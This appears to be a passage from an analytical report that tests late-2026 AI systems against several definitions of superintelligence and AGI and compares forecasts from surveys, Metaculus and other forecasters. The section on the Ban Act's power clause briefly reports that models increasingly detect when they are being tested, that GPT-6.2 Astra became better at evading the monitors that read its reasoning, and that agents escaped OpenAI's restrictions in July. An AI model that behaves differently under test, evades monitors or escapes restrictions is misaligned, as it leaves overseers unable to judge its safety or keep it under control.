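"Unmet" in the table means that the available evidence shows the best systems fall short of the definition. "Undecidable" means that two people could accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether the definition is met, or that no acceptable test could settle the matter.

| Definition | What someone would have to show | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | Far better than humans in virtually every domain | Solutions to open problems, but unreliable recall and rejected research | Unmet |
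| Economic | Much better than professionals at most paid work | 41.3 per cent of projects on the Remote Labor Index | Unmet |
| Strategic | Better than the best humans at work that brings power | Persuasion that beats experts, and strong hacking | Undecidable |
| Speed and number | Everything a human mind can do, much faster or in many copies | Hundreds of proofs in one release | Unmet |
| DeepMind's threshold | Better than tens of thousands of experts at virtually every task | A few open problems solved within hours | Unmet |
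| Ban Act: breadth | Exceeds human performance in most domains | The same results as for all areas | Undecidable |
| Ban Act: power | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Escaped agents and simulated attacks | Undecidable |

**All areas.** The systems of late 2026 don't meet this definition, because their failures are too varied to count as the few exceptions that "virtually" allows. The best systems make factual errors that a careful person would avoid by looking things up. Epoch AI tried six systems on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Each of these weaknesses affects many domains, since a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer all need reliable facts. The verdict may depend on how one lists domains, and the systems would look much better on a list of school subjects. But they would still have to be far ahead of people, and there is little evidence of that outside mathematics,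 programming and perhaps persuasion.

**Economic.** A system that matches or beats the freelancer on 41.3 per cent of projects has not outperformed people at most of this work, and superintelligence requires doing so by a large margin. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so it is unclear whether Astra meets even the company's definition of AGI.

OpenAI has published more about GPT-6.2 Astra, but mostly in comparison with other models. On GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval, it scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That doesn't show how either model compares with a professional. A test that involves reading financial spreadsheets and reports is more useful, because it measures consistency, which an analyst's job requires. The model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions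 correctly on all five attempts.

This verdict could change depending on which work is tested. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose test domains by their share of GDP, because AI is not affecting all parts of the economy equally. Their test, GDPx, covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, including chip design, biology, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. AI might surpass professionals in these fields years before it does so in the economy as a whole. The list is also more like Carlsmith's than like one based on wages.

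**Strategic.** Carlsmith does not specify how many kinds of powerful work a system must master, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether the condition is met. If persuasion alone is enough, and the results of Hackenburg and colleagues hold up, today's systems already qualify. If research and strategy are needed as well, they probably don't, since Kirgis and colleagues found that AI systems' research fell short and nobody has tested whether a system could win a long political struggle. Today's systems are much further from having Bostrom's superpowers, because none outdoes the rest of civilization at hacking or persuasion when other people have AI too.

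**Speed and number.** AI systems already work faster than humans in some fields. Genewein and colleagues cite a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But Bostrom's speed form requires a system to do whatever a typical human mind can do, and running faster does not help a model that sticks with the wrong approach. Someone who applied the definition to each field separately could say that speed superintelligence has arrived in programming and in writing formal proofs, but they would be describing narrow superhuman systems.

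**DeepMind's threshold.** This verdict is the most secure because Genewein and colleagues let the human group rely on its best member. Every project that a single freelancer still does better than the system therefore counts against it.

The Erdős results do fit the definition on a small scale. Mathematicians had far more than ten years to settle those problems and could not, and Astra settled one in 15 hours. But tens of thousands of mathematicians had not worked exclusively on that problem, and the definition requires the same kind of success at "virtually all tasks."

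**The Ban Act's breadth clause.** Whether GPT-6.2 Astra meets this clause still depends on which humans a court would compare it with. It probably exceeds the median adult in most domains testable in writing, but it clearly does not exceed the best human in each. Axios quotes Sanders describing what he wants to ban as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". This suggests a comparison with the best human, and by that standard GPT-6.2 Astra does not meet the clause. A court might give some weight to a sponsor's remark, but it would start from the bill's wording.

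To apply the Ban Act's power clause, inspectors would have to rely on separate tests of hacking and persuasion. These tests are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also found that, in some tests, the newer model was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves differently during tests could look safer or less capable than it is.

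The clause is probably unmet. The agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in July did not stop the company from shutting them down, and every such system still depends on data centres that people run. But a prosecutor would need a more certain answer, and someone who thinks the developer should have to prove its system safe would treat the clause as met until it did. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can prove this. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine how dangerous a model might become.

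They were criticising a proposal that Dario Amodei published on 30 November. It would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models, and possibly to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Officials could enforce the wait without deciding whether a model is superintelligent, but they would still need to decide which models are powerful enough to require it.

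### Two questions, 69 years apart

Forecasts of future systems depend on wording at least as much as these verdicts do. The clearest evidence comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI research venues.

The survey described the full automation of human work in two ways, and the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one. They asked one group about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and the other about when machines would be better and cheaper than people in every occupation. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought full automation would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the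 curves.

| Survey year | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Automating all occupations should therefore come no later than automating all tasks. Respondents were assigned their question at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from one group being more optimistic about AI.

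One likely cause is that people picture different things. Someone asked about "every task" may think of things a computer could do, such as translating a page or writing a program, while someone asked about "every occupation" may think of a surgeon's whole working day, including nervous patients and unexpected bleeding. The occupation group also estimated dates for several particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult example in mind when they answered the general question.

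Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast date for every task moved 13 years closer, and their date for every occupation moved 48 years closer. Even so, the choice between "task" and "occupation" in 2023 made a bigger difference to the date than a year of news about AI.

### What other forecasters are predicting

Current forecasts use definitions that differ much more than "task" and "occupation" do.

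Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two well-known questions about general AI. The question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass tests that include a form of the Turing test, a university entrance exam in mathematics and the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, and to do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The system must also assemble a model car from instructions, so the question depends partly on progress in robotics.

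The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a panel of superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Futures has forecast the most demanding event, an AI vastly better than the best professional at every cognitive task.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
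|---|---|---|
| AI Futures' *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | Vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | By about early 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI", including the model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

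AI Futures has revised its dates more than once since publishing the scenario, so the first row is more useful as a comparison of ideas than as a current forecast.

The institute's dates need another adjustment because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80 per cent. If half of this probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

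An even chance comes later than 2050, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A newspaper that printed "experts expect AGI in 2050" would overstate the experts' confidence.

The Metaculus date for weakly general AI is misleading in a different way. The system must have seen very few examples of the exam in training, but modern models have read nearly everything on the internet. Someone would have to build or adapt a system for these particular tests, run them and announce the result. A forecaster might believe that AI has been able to pass the tests for years and still answer 2028, because nobody has bothered to set them up and run them.

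### Words or progress

Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer the same three questions. Anna expects fast progress, and Ben thinks everything will take twice as long, counting from 2026.

| AI outperforms experts at | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Most remote jobs | 2029 | 2032 |
| 95 per cent of remote jobs | 2034 | 2042 |
| Every remote job | 2046 | 2066 |

The dates within each column differ because the definitions differ, and the dates within each row differ because Anna and Ben disagree about how fast AI will progress. If a journalist asks Anna about "every" job and Ben about "most" jobs, she will say 2046 and he will say 2032. Readers will think Anna is the more sceptical of the two, even though she expects progress to be twice as fast as Ben does.

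Comparing how demanding two events are can sometimes show whether forecasters disagree about progress, even when each forecaster has dated only one of them. An AI that met AI Futures' definition of superintelligence would also meet the institute's definition of AGI, because a system vastly better than the best professional at every cognitive task is also better than the 90th percentile. Superintelligence therefore cannot come before AGI under these definitions, yet AI Futures' scenario places it about twenty years before the experts' date for AGI. The difference in definitions cannot explain this gap, since it should make the date for superintelligence later.

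They seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up AI research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, and its successors take over more and more of the research until superintelligence arrives within about a year. Someone who expects experiments, chip supplies or a shortage of good ideas to hold these successors back would add years or decades to that timeline. The findings of Kirgis and colleagues bear on this question, as will later counts of how often people have to step in.

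The institute's two panels answered the same question, so the gap between them also reflects a disagreement about progress, but it is only three years. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating how fast AI is advancing.

The Metaculus and institute definitions are harder to compare because a system could meet either one without meeting the other. It could assemble the model car and pass Metaculus's other tests but still be worse than a good lawyer, which would rule it out under the institute's definition. Another system might outperform nine out of ten lawyers, and professionals in every other office job, but be unable to assemble the car because it has no robot hands. The 18-year gap between October 2032 and 2050 could therefore come from wording, from different views about progress, or from both. Asking the same people both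 questions would help separate these explanations.
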